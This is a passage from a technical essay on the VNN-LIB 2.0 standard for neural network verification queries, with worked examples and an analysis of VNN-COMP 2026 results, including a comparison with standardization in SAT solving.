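Roy and colleagues identified 14 items that a model format has to provide before a query about its models can have a meaning. They call the collection a network theory. The right-hand column shows what a theory for ONNX might contain for the two-neuron network.

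| Group | Item | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | element types | `float32`, `int32` |
| | tensors | arrays as ONNX stores them |
| | models | the `.onnx` file |
| | references to node outputs | the names `a`, `h` and `y` |
| | a model's final outputs, in order | `y` |
| Typing | which numbers belong to an element type | 1.5 is a `float32` but not an `int32` |
| | the type and shape of a tensor | (1, 1) can be a `float32` tensor of shape [1,2] |
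| | the types of a model's inputs and outputs | [1,2] in, [1,1] out |
| | the type of a node output | `h` has shape [1,2] |
| | when two models are isomorphic | same graph, possibly different weights |
| Meaning | the values in each element type | all 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| | the mathematical tensor behind a stored one | the pair (1, 1) |
| | the function that computes each node output | `h` is relu of x0 + x1 and x0 − x1 |
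| | arithmetic and comparisons | 32-bit addition, including its rounding |

The grammar, type rules and semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 refer only to these items, not to ONNX. If a new version of ONNX adds a number format, someone has to update the theory, but the VNN-LIB standard can stay the same. In practice, each opset would have its own theory. The query file does not mention the opset because the verifier can read it from the network file. Nothing on the list is specific to ONNX, so someone could also write a theory for PyTorch's model files.

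Roy and colleagues supply the list, but filling it in is most of the work. The hardest item is the function that each model computes, because it requires a precise definition of every operator. The ONNX working group on a safety-related profile is writing such definitions for some operators, but Roy and colleagues note that it had not announced a release date as of 2026. Until those definitions exist, the precise meaning of a VNN-LIB 2.0 query depends on a theory that nobody has fully written down.

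The abstraction is still useful in the meantime because it shows where a disagreement comes from. Suppose two verifiers give different answers because they treat integer overflow differently. Under version 2.0, the query means the same thing for both, and the difference is in the network theory. Under version 1.0, they might also have interpreted the query differently, with no way to tell which interpretation was correct.

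### Declaring a network

A version 2.0 file has a version line, one or more network declarations and then the assertions. The version line lets a tool report that it cannot handle the file instead of misreading it. After that line, the query for property B, that y stays below 1.5, looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
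(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

X and Y no longer have a special meaning. The declarations make them inputs and outputs, and any other names would work. `X[0,1]` is the element in row 0 and column 1, which is x1. Every reference to an element needs one index per dimension.

The user connects the declared name `f` to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, not in the declaration itself. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by order, not name. Roy and colleagues chose this so that a benchmark keeps working if someone re-exports the network and the exporter picks different names.

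The verifier also has to check that the network file fits the declaration, which catches some mistakes that version 1.0 could not. If the query declares a colour image of shape [1,3,32,32] and the network takes [1,32,32,3], the verifier rejects the pair. In version 1.0 both would have been lists of 3,072 numbers. The check would still miss an error where a tool swaps x0 and x1, since the shape is [1,2] either way, or where two image inputs of the same shape are in the wrong order.

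VNN-LIB 2.0 makes large queries shorter. One line now declares all 150,528 inputs of the contest's largest image classifier. But the format has no way to bound a whole tensor at once, so a query that bounds every input above and below still needs 301,056 comparisons.

Networks may have several inputs and outputs. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the network receives an image and ten numbers of metadata and returns the corners of a box around an object together with scores for 1,000 classes. A query can also constrain values inside the network. Adding the following line between the input and output declarations of `f` gives access to the two neurons, which the ONNX file calls `h`:

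```
(declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "h")
```

Adding `(assert (> H[0,1] 0.0))` to the query for property B would restrict it to counterexamples on which the second neuron is active. The point (1, 0.75) is one, since h1 is 1.75, h2 is 0.25 and y is 1.5. Here the name does have to match the ONNX file, so exporting the network again can break this kind of query.

Each variable has an element type, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. The type checker reports an error before verification starts if a query compares a `float32` score with an `int16` coordinate. It also reports an error for `X[0,2]` in the query above, because the input has no third column.

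### What a query means

The verifier receives a query and a network file for each declared name. Its task, in Roy and colleagues' definition, is to decide whether a suitable choice of inputs exists. For a given choice, the values of all the variables follow in two steps. Each input variable takes the tensor chosen for it. Each hidden or output variable takes the value that the network theory assigns to that node for those inputs. If Δ(M, X) stands for the resulting table of values, with M for the network files and X for the chosen inputs, the definition reads:

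> The query is satisfiable for M if there are input tensors X such that every assertion is true in Δ(M, X).

For property B, the input (1, 1) makes all five assertions true, so the answer is sat.

This definition settles two questions that version 1.0 left to convention. First, assertions describe the counterexample, so a file that lists the safe outputs is a query for a safe output. Second, a counterexample consists of inputs only. Under version 1.0, the contest had to decide how to treat counterexample files whose outputs were missing or wrong.

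It also shows how negating a property by hand can go wrong. The language has `and` and `or` but no `not`, which rarely matters, because the opposite of y < 1.5 is y ≥ 1.5. The exception is the special value NaN ("not a number"), which an overflow in floating-point arithmetic can lead to. Under the usual rules, NaN is neither below 1.5 nor at least 1.5, so a network that outputs NaN breaks property B, but the query above would not find it. The query would also need `(!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])` as an alternative, since NaN is the only value that differs from itself. This problem could not arise in version 1.0, which declared every value as a real number.

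### Monotonicity with two declared copies

Monotonicity in x0 needed a merged network in version 1.0. In version 2.0 the query can use the original file twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

; the first input lies in the unit square
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
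(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

; the second has the same x1 and an x0 at least as large
(assert (== U[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (>= U[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (<= U[0,0] 1.0))

; the output falls
(assert (< V[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

The type `real` means the verifier must calculate with exact numbers. A counterexample would consist of two points, one for X and one for U. The points X = (0, 0.5) and U = (1, 0.5), for example, give Y = 0.5 and V = 1. The output rises, so the last assertion is false and this pair is not a counterexample. No counterexample exists, so the correct answer is `unsat`.

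The line `(equal-to f)` requires `f` and `g` to be the same ONNX file, not just two files that compute the same function. Without this line, a user could mistakenly give the verifier two different files and learn how two networks compare instead of whether one network is monotonic.

The line also gives the verifier information it can use. Both inputs lie in the unit square, so whatever it has proved about `f` on the square holds for `g` as well. It needs to prove only once that the first neuron is always active, for example. More importantly, it knows which neurons correspond and that their weights are identical, so it can follow the difference between the two copies through the network. Let d be the increase in x0:

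| Quantity | Value in `g` minus value in `f` |
| --- | --- |
| x0 | d |
| x1 | 0 |
| x0 + x1 | d |
| h1 | d, because the neuron is active in both copies |
| x0 − x1 | d |
| h2 | between 0 and d |
| y | between 0 and d |

The row for h2 uses the fact that ReLU preserves order and never enlarges a difference. Since y is h1 − h2, y changes by d minus an amount between 0 and d. This change cannot be negative, which proves monotonicity without any splits. Bounding the two copies separately gave a change in [−4, 4], and using the exact range of y narrowed it only to [−2, 2].

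For networks with the same graph but different weights, the query can use `isomorphic-to` instead. Suppose retraining the small network changes the weight of x0 in the first neuron from 1 to 1.1. On the same input, the old and new outputs differ by 0.1·x0, so by at most 0.1. A verifier that pairs up the neurons can find this bound quickly, whereas interval bounds computed separately for each network allow a difference anywhere from −3 to 3.1. But facts about one network no longer carry over automatically to the other, since a neuron that is always active with one set of weights may not be with the other set.

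Roy and colleagues write that sharing such deductions makes verification drastically more efficient. The example makes this plausible, but they report no experiment. The declaration only permits the sharing, and each verifier's developers still have to implement it.

To keep these relations simple, a network may refer only to one that has no such line itself. A query with three copies of a network therefore declares the second and third equal to the first. This loses no information, because two networks equal to the same network are equal to each other.

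### The type `real`

Replacing `real` with `float32` changes the answer to the monotonicity query. Suppose x1 = 0.000000002 in both copies, with x0 = 0 in the first and x0 = 1 in the second. The first copy returns 0.000000002, but the second returns 0 because of the rounding error in the earlier example. The output falls even though x0 rises, so the answer is `sat`.

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, so strictly speaking they cannot answer `float32` queries. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers or let them keep ignoring rounding without saying so, so they require whoever writes the query to choose the number type. A user who chooses `real` explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on the real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. A `float32` query is about the rounded computation, so a proof in exact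 arithmetic does not answer it.

A query must use `real` everywhere or nowhere. To give queries that use `real` a meaning, Roy and colleagues build a second network theory from an existing one. The new theory has `real` as its only element type and keeps the same model files, but a file now fits a declaration if their shapes match, whatever number format the file uses. Someone has to supply the function on real numbers that each model stands for, which is easy for matrix multiplication and ReLU but less clear for an operator whose purpose is to round. The rest of the language works unchanged for the new theory, which is probably the best evidence that the abstraction is good.

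The type is useful because readers of a result can now see which of the two questions the verifier answered, though it does not make any verifier more reliable.

### A formal version, parsers and a command line

Roy and colleagues also wrote the syntax, type rules and semantics in Agda, a programming language and proof checker. Agda rejects definitions that do not fit together. For example, if the semantics omitted one of the comparisons in the grammar, Agda would report the gap, which human readers of a long document might miss. Agda cannot check whether the definitions are the ones that people in the field wanted. The Agda version can also serve as a basis for proofs about other programs, such as tools that simplify queries or check proof certificates.

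Verifier developers are more likely to use the parser. It is a C++ library with versions for Python and Julia, and it checks types as well as syntax. The Python package from VNN-LIB can also rewrite a query as a disjunction of conjunctions, or convert it to the format that earlier contests used. A team can thus read version 2.0 files without rebuilding the rest of its verifier, as long as the query uses only features that the old format supported. The parsers' developers report a speed-up over existing parsers but do not name the ones they compared.

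Few verifiers will support the whole language, so the standard includes logics, which are named subsets of the language, as in SMT-LIB. A verifier for simple robustness queries might support only linear constraints on a single network. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* also describes a common command line for starting a verifier and checking which features it supports. A program can then check whether a verifier accepts queries with two networks before sending one that might crash it.

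The VNN-LIB project has begun to collect these replies. According to VNN-LIB, its Solver Database installs each registered verifier once, runs its `supports` command and records the answer. A user can then search, for example, for all verifiers that handle convolutions and a given kind of arithmetic. The database is only as accurate as the recorded replies, since it does not test the verifiers on actual queries.

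### The first contest with version 2.0

VNN-COMP 2026 took place seven months after the release. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular benchmarks came with files in both versions. This is stronger evidence of adoption by benchmark authors than by verifiers, because a tool that met an unknown construct in a 2.0 file could fall back on the 1.0 file for the same instance. SobolBox, which reads only version 1.0, entered 11 benchmarks. Version 1.0 could express all of these instances, with modified networks where necessary, so none of them depended on the new features.

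The extended track was a better test, because four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Going by their names, each one exercises a different part of the language:

| Benchmark | Feature suggested by the name |
| --- | --- |
| monotonic_acasxu | two copies of one network |
| isomorphic_acasxu | two networks with the same graph |
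| smart_turn_multimodal | several inputs |
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear | products of variables |

Seven of the 13 verifiers entered none of the four. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, n2v and SuperSimple entered all four, and CORA entered the two with ACAS Xu networks.

α,β-CROWN's full marks in the extended track mean that it had the best result, alone or shared, on each of the four. Vibecheck's 574 points mean that it earned at least 374 of the 400 available there, even if it had full marks on the other two benchmarks. By the same reasoning PyRAT earned at least 278, so it must have scored on at least three of the four. CORA entered nothing else in the track and was among the six verifiers with any points, so it solved something too. These scores are relative to the best verifier. They show that several tools could already work with the new kinds of query, but not how many of the 200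 instances any of them solved.

PyRAT's developers say their method of computing bounds suited the new queries because it tracks relations between values. In the monotonicity query, x1 is the same in both copies. A verifier that stores a separate range [0, 1] for each copy can only show that the difference between the two values lies between −1 and 1. PyRAT uses zonotopes, which can represent both values as 0.5 + 0.5·e, where e is the same unknown number between −1 and 1, so the difference is exactly 0. Teams whose tools store only one box of input ranges have to change more than the parser.

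Agate reads version 2.0 with its own parser instead of the shared one. That parser did not support strict inequalities, so it would have failed on the last line of the monotonicity query above. Ladner and colleagues want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027 and to run the tools through the standard command line. Tools would then have no 1.0 files to fall back on and would lose points for such gaps.

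### What the language still cannot express

Most of the workarounds from version 1.0 are no longer necessary in principle. LinearizeNN would not need its extra layers, because an assertion can now compare an output directly with a formula in the inputs, such as `(> Y[0,0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0,0]) 0.1))`. A cersyve query could declare its three networks separately and use equalities to pass the output of one to the next. But the only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication. The ml4acopf benchmark needs sines and cosines, so its network would still have to compute them.

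The language also has no quantifiers. A solver checks whether some input satisfies the query, which suits any property that should hold for all inputs, but not the property that in every state of an aircraft at least one available command is safe. A counterexample to that property would be a state in which all commands are unsafe, and the language has no way to express "all commands".

VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no conversion between number types, even where it would be harmless. A 16-bit number always has an exact 32-bit equivalent, but a query cannot add or compare the two. This limits one of the uses Roy and colleagues have in mind for `isomorphic-to`, which is to compare a network with a version in a smaller number format. The two networks may have different types, but if their inputs and outputs differ in type, no assertion can relate them. A query can use `real` instead, but the proof then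 covers the change in the weights and leaves out the rounding, which may be much of what an engineer wants to know about a 16-bit network.

All networks in a query must use the same opset, or the verifier should report an error. A user who wants to compare a network from 2021 with its successor may have to convert one of the files first, which carries risks. Roy and colleagues say they are discussing how to relax this rule for compatible opsets. They have also received proposals to add derivatives of networks and a standard format for proof certificates.

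### What Vehicle and CAISAR could gain

Few engineers will want to write these queries by hand when a higher-level language such as Vehicle or CAISAR can generate them. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* uses the robustness of a handwritten-digit classifier as an example. The user supplies the network, the images, their labels, a value of 0.1 for ε and one file stating the property. Vehicle generates the queries, runs the verifier and uses the answers to determine whether the property holds. It also translates any counterexample back into the property's terms.

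An older edition of the Vehicle manual lists only one query format, Marabou's. For such a tool, the most immediate benefit of version 2.0 would be a single output format that works with many verifiers, including for properties that involve several networks. Daggitt also works on Vehicle, so he knew this need first-hand. CAISAR supports more verifiers, but its developers have to keep up with changes in each one. Its release notes mention updated settings for α,β-CROWN and another tool, AIMOS, to match changes in those programs. A common command line would make much of this work unnecessary.

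These languages would still be useful because VNN-LIB 2.0 does not represent units or scaling, so its bounds apply to the numbers that the network receives. The ACAS Xu example in CAISAR includes functions that convert between physical quantities and the network's scaled inputs, so the user can write the property in feet and radians.

A less immediate benefit of the formal semantics is that front-end developers could now state, and perhaps prove, that the original property holds if every generated query is unsat. Such a proof would depend on the network theory and on the number type in the queries. A front end that always wrote `real` would work with most of today's verifiers, but that type allows them to ignore rounding, and the front end's users would never see the declaration.

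## Whether standardization helped as it did in SAT solving

People who credit shared formats with speeding up a field may mean that tools became comparable and problems reusable, that new tools became easier to build and enter in contests, or that the algorithms got better. Any of these can be true without the others. In SAT solving, reruns of old solvers show that the algorithms improved, but not how much of the improvement the format caused. The evidence for neural network verification is weaker, and VNN-COMP differs from the older SAT and SMT contests.

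| Need | SAT Competition | SMT-COMP | VNN-COMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input format | DIMACS, one file with the whole problem | SMT-LIB, one script with the whole problem | VNN-LIB for the property, ONNX for the network |
| Answer format | solutions and several standard proof formats | models, but no common proof format | counterexamples, but no proof format |
| Checking | a program checks every solution, and every proof in the Main Track | recorded answers, with models checked in one track | the organisers run the network on each counterexample, and only rivals can refute unsat |
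| Hardware | the same for everyone in a track | the same for everyone in a track | a choice of three machines of similar cost |
| Problems | mostly new instances from entrants, with a cap per participant | a random sample from a public library | whole benchmarks from entrants and outsiders, chosen by entrants' votes |

### Where the likeness to SAT fails

Every SAT solver can attempt every DIMACS file, but not every verifier can attempt every ONNX network, because verifiers differ in the operators and network sizes they can handle. In the results that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026, all 13 verifiers solved at least one ACAS Xu instance. Only five solved any instance of the object detection benchmark, four of the large image classifier VGGNet16, and three of the traffic sign benchmark, whose networks reduce many values to +1 or −1.

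Inexact arithmetic also makes the results less clear-cut. The new adaptive cruise control benchmark has 50 instances. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers gave full points to opposite answers on at least one instance, which could not happen with a SAT formula. No tool was penalised. The likely reason is the 2026 rule under which a counterexample that narrowly misses the output bound earns points but does not count against a rival's proof.

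The lack of proofs matters more as verifiers get stronger. α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 unsat answers in the regular track that nobody refuted. In the SAT Competition's Main Track, each would have needed a proof that passed a checker.

The problems also change with machine learning practice. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers using recent advances in certified training, which makes networks easier to prove robust. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994, and those timeouts took about 830 hours. On one dataset, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. New applications of SAT solving can also produce harder formulas, but they do not require solvers to support new operators.

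### Comparable tools and reusable problems

The claim about comparison has the best support. Before the shared formats, Shriver and colleagues tested 13 verifiers and found that only 68 of 223 combinations of verifier and benchmark (30%) could run without a translator. In 2026, 13 verifiers and the regular track's 24 benchmarks made 312 combinations, and the published results show at least one correct answer for 211 of them (68%).

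The 2026 test was stricter than that of Shriver and colleagues, who checked only whether a verifier could start and left out combinations with unsupported activation functions. But the 2026 entrants had months to prepare for benchmarks they had voted for, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. The difference is still large enough to suggest that most of the old translation problem is gone.

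Researchers now also use each other's problems more easily. The format of Neurify's benchmark, which has 200 properties of a self-driving network, kept other verifiers from using it. But in 2026, five other verifiers reported proofs on the vision transformer benchmark that grew out of the α,β-CROWN team's own research, although the answers of one of them, ACT, remain doubtful.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen went a step further with Relusplitter, a program that turns old contest instances into harder ones. It looks for neurons that are always active or always inactive and rewrites them so that a verifier can no longer settle them at once. The two-neuron network shows the idea. On its input square, h1 always equals x0 + x1, so one could replace it with this:

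```
h1 = relu(x0 + x1 - 1) - relu(1 - x0 - x1) + 1
```

The outputs on the square stay the same, but x0 + x1 − 1 can be positive or negative there, so two neurons that might need splitting have replaced one that didn't. Li and Nguyen applied their program to instances from ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks from earlier contests. Without common file formats, they would have had to write a separate version of the program for each benchmark.

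It is harder to judge how far the formats have spread outside research. Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark on component lifetimes to strengthen ties between the aerospace industry and people who build verifiers. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, and SafeIntelligence paid for the computation in 2026. These examples show that companies are interested in the contest, but not that their engineers use VNN-LIB in daily work. In the helicopter project described earlier, engineers used ONNX as a step towards C code for an aircraft computer.

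The formats should also make it easier to rerun old verifiers on equal terms, as Biere and colleagues did for SAT solvers. The contest's networks, queries and evaluation platform are public, and entrants must supply scripts that install and run their tools. Licences could be an obstacle. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is closed source. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT need the commercial program Gurobi for some or all of their work. The SAT Competition avoids part of this problem by requiring entrants to release their source code.

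### Vibecheck and the cost of entry

Vibecheck, which came second in both tracks, is the most striking case for the claim that shared standards make entry easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that a programmer describes what they want and an AI system writes most of the code.

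According to its team in the 2026 report, Vibecheck combines most of the field's established techniques. It has bound propagation, two ways of representing sets of values more precisely than boxes do (zonotopes and star sets), and an exact optimisation method for ReLU networks. It also adjusts its bounds in the style of α-CROWN, an optimised form of bound propagation. The team describes only its branch-and-bound program for graphics processors as "maybe new".

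Shared standards probably helped a great deal in developing Vibecheck, whose code a language model wrote. A coding assistant works best when it can test each change automatically, and VNN-COMP supplies thousands of problems in one format, many with answers from earlier years. The assistant can check a counterexample by running the network. The SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench benchmarks can also expose false proofs, and Vibecheck received no penalty on either. This gives some reassurance about the code, but most of Vibecheck's 1,947 unsat answers have no such check.

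But Vibecheck's developers already had experience in the field. Bak has helped organise the contest since 2021, wrote its example parser and created nnenum, one of its strongest early entrants. He also co-proposed two of the 2026 benchmarks and proposed a third. An expert with a coding assistant might have built a good verifier quickly even without standard formats, although testing it would have taken much longer. One case is not enough to separate the contributions of the assistant, the developers' experience, the published methods and the formats.

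Teams of one or two people developed seven of the 13 verifiers in 2026, so small teams can take part. Their results ranged from second place (Vibecheck) to last (Agate). Agate's only developer, David Shriver, knew the problem of incompatible formats better than almost anyone. Yet the gaps in his parser and the bug in his counterexample files suggest that supporting the common interface is still a substantial part of the work.

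Participation numbers don't show that entering clearly became easier either. The contest had no more teams in 2026 than in 2021, and more than a third of the teams that registered in 2022 never submitted a tool. The formats may have made each benchmark easier to support, but the contest kept adding benchmarks, and a team has to support most of them to rank high.

The SAT Competition now gives AI-generated solvers separate awards, whereas VNN-COMP ranked Vibecheck alongside the other tools. If coding assistants keep improving, writing a parser or supporting another operator will take less work whatever the format. The contest's problems and checks may then matter more to newcomers than the translation work that a shared format saves.

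### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

To show that the algorithms improved, one would want results on the same problems over many years. ACAS Xu comes closest to providing them, because its networks and properties have not changed.

| Year | Verifier | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Reluplex | property 1 proved on 41 of 45 networks in nearly 110 hours |
| 2021 | nnenum and α,β-CROWN | 185 of 186 instances each |
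| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck | all 186 instances |

The 2026 run times listed by Ladner and colleagues show how large the change has been. The order and results of the first 45 instances suggest that they are property 1 on each network. PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds, and all 45 together in little more than a minute.

Faster hardware cannot explain all of this. nnenum took about eight minutes on the same 45 instances without a graphics processor. Its machine had 64 virtual processors, so it used at most about nine processor-hours. Reluplex used more than ten times that and left four networks unsolved. Unless processors became more than ten times faster in those nine years, better methods must account for part of the gain.

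Most of the improvement had happened by 2021, the first year of the shared formats, which weakens the claim that the formats caused it. Until then, researchers had converted ACAS Xu by hand, so a shared problem may have helped more than a shared file format. Since 2021 the benchmark has had almost no room to show progress. A newer version of nnenum, on different hardware, solved two fewer instances in 2026 than nnenum had in 2021, so small changes from year to year mean little.

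The image benchmarks leave more room for improvement but have changed too much to show a simple trend. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a similar collection with 200 classes, both date from the 2022 contest. The current CIFAR-100 version keeps only two of the four original networks, both medium-sized, and leaves out images that basic bound propagation could verify. TinyImageNet was filtered in a similar way. In 2026 the best verifiers solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 89% of the TinyImageNet instances, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. A different choice of networks or images could change these percentages even if no verifier improved.

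Relusplitter offers some indirect evidence. Li and Nguyen built it because they found many older benchmarks so easy or so hard that they didn't distinguish between modern verifiers. Its 2026 benchmark mixes original instances with harder versions, which have three times the time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances. The leading verifiers now seem able to solve many older problems even in a deliberately harder form, but the old verifiers did not run on the same set.

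Among other ideas for future contests, Ladner and colleagues suggest scored benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. The instances and time limits of such a benchmark would have to stay the same, which would make it easier to tune verifiers for it. One remedy would be to keep part of the benchmark secret and also run old verifiers on it.

### What a basic verifier can solve

SuperSimple, a baseline tool that does no splitting, gives another way to judge progress. Kaulen wrote it partly for teaching and ran it on a machine without a graphics processor. Its run times can also show when an advanced verifier takes longer than necessary on easy instances.

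SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances in 2026, nearly half as many as the winner. That total combines two very different results:

| Answers in the regular track | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sat | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| unsat | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |
| sat, without safeNLP | 345 | 520 | 66% |
| unsat, without safeNLP | 383 | 1,564 | 24% |

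A simple search thus finds most of the counterexamples that the winner finds, although the share is lower outside the large safeNLP benchmark. Advanced methods matter mainly for proofs, and their advantage varies widely by benchmark. SuperSimple proved none of the filtered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances, but it proved 120 properties on the malware benchmark, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

SuperSimple is also a rough stand-in for an older verifier, since its search method dates from 2017 and its two forms of bound propagation from 2018 and 2021. The gap in proofs therefore roughly indicates how much splitting, newer techniques, better engineering and graphics processors add to methods that existed when the shared formats arrived. The gap overstates progress since then, because branch and bound for neural networks was already known in 2017. A fair comparison would require running a complete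 verifier from 2021 on the same machine.

### Graphics processors and one family of methods

The best verifiers in 2026, as in 2025, combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Much of this combination came from machine learning research, and its main parts are older than the shared formats or about the same age:

| Method | What it added | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN | linear bounds for general activation functions | 2018 |
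| auto_LiRPA | such bounds for many kinds of network, in a shared library | 2020 |
| α-CROWN | bounds that the verifier improves by optimisation | 2021 |
| β-CROWN | efficient bounds after splitting on neurons | 2021 |
| GCP-CROWN | extra constraints that tighten the bounds | 2022 |
| BICCOS | constraints learned during branch and bound | 2024 |

CROWN, auto_LiRPA, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS appeared at NeurIPS and α-CROWN at ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. Machine learning researchers already had PyTorch, powerful graphics processors and a strong interest in image classifiers that small changes to an image can fool. They would probably have developed faster bound propagation even without VNN-LIB. GRASP and Chaff also introduced their main ideas before the regular SAT contest began.

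Graphics processors suit verifiers because bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplications, and a verifier can bound many branches at once. SAT solvers spend much of their time following chains of forced values, which is harder to divide among thousands of small processors. Verifiers could therefore gain from hardware that companies were building for machine learning. The contest results do not show how much they gained, because no verifier officially ran on both kinds of machine in the same year.

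One team has done much of this work. The University of Illinois reported in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) that Huan Zhang's group had won VNN-COMP for the fourth consecutive year. The group won again in 2025 and 2026, so it has won every contest that had a ranking. The winners of SAT contests have changed much more often.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, also has an unusually complete lead. In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances across the 24 regular benchmarks. Choosing the best verifier for each benchmark would have raised the total to only 3,165, leaving aside ACT's doubtful answers on vision transformers. This suggests that choosing a different tool for each benchmark would add little, although the totals don't show whether two verifiers solved different instances of the same benchmark.

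Careful tuning for each benchmark may account for part of the lead. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos presented a 2026 paper on choosing α,β-CROWN's settings automatically. If a program can find good settings for a new network, an engineer could get closer to the performance seen in the contest.

Other teams have adopted the winner's ideas, much as SAT developers built on MiniSat. SuperSimple uses the α,β-CROWN team's library, as NeuralSAT did when Zhou and colleagues tested it. Bright and Vibecheck have their own versions of the team's methods. The contest plausibly helped spread those methods, since its results showed every year which approach worked best on a wide range of problems. Open code and the team's papers also helped. It is reasonable to credit the contest with faster copying and wider testing, but there is much less evidence that it produced the main algorithmic advances.

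### Whether the format narrowed the problems

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) write that VNN-COMP aims to compare tools fairly and objectively, make interfaces more standard and bring the community together. The organisers have never claimed that the contest alone drives progress. It has done well by its stated aims, but critics can still argue that it drew effort towards problems that fitted its format.

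The choice of benchmarks gives them some support. At least 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, containing 2,227 of the 3,373 instances (about two thirds), test whether a classifier or detector keeps the right answer when a single image or sentence changes slightly. This property, robustness, is easy to express in VNN-LIB 1.0, and anyone with labelled data can generate more instances. But robustness was already popular in machine learning, so the format does not fully explain its large share. Weighting benchmarks equally also limits the effect of robustness on the ranking.

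Benchmark proposers have also simplified networks because of the limits of existing verifiers, rather than those of the property language. The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one kind of normalisation with another. For its object detection benchmark, it replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. For a benchmark on the stability of a flying robot, it trained a small ReLU network to imitate the robot's motion, which avoided trigonometric functions. The entrants' vote gives proposers another reason to avoid operators that few tools support.

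Several verifiers could answer new kinds of query within months of VNN-LIB 2.0 allowing them. α,β-CROWN solved all 200 instances of the four benchmarks that existed only in the new format, while Vibecheck solved 187 and PyRAT 139. This supports the critics, because it suggests that the old language excluded some problems that verifiers could have handled with modest extra work. The most informative benchmark compares two ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its properties and refuted four. All 50 properties in the monotonicity benchmark were false, so it tested only whether verifiers could find counterexamples.

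The organisers can reply that it was sensible to start with a simple language. In 2021 many verifiers could barely exchange robustness problems, and a richer standard might have had no users. SMT-LIB also gained features over time. The drawback is that five years of tools and benchmarks were designed for boxes of inputs and a single network.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) makes a different criticism, arguing that existing verifiers check the neural network but cannot rule out faults in the software that runs it. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, therefore consists of 912 verification problems in plain C, in the format of the software verification contest SV-COMP. A C program specifies the number types and most of the order of calculation, which an ONNX file leaves partly open. A verifier for C could in principle catch the rounding error that makes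 the two-neuron network return 0 for a positive x1.

This precision limits the size of the networks that can be verified. The largest networks in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 have about 170,000 parameters, whereas VGGNet16 has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for all 18 VGGNet16 properties in 2026. Some of those properties allow changes to only a few pixels, so comparing parameter counts overstates the difference in difficulty. Still, engineers may be able to check the code itself for a small controller, but they currently have little choice except to verify an idealised version of a large image network.
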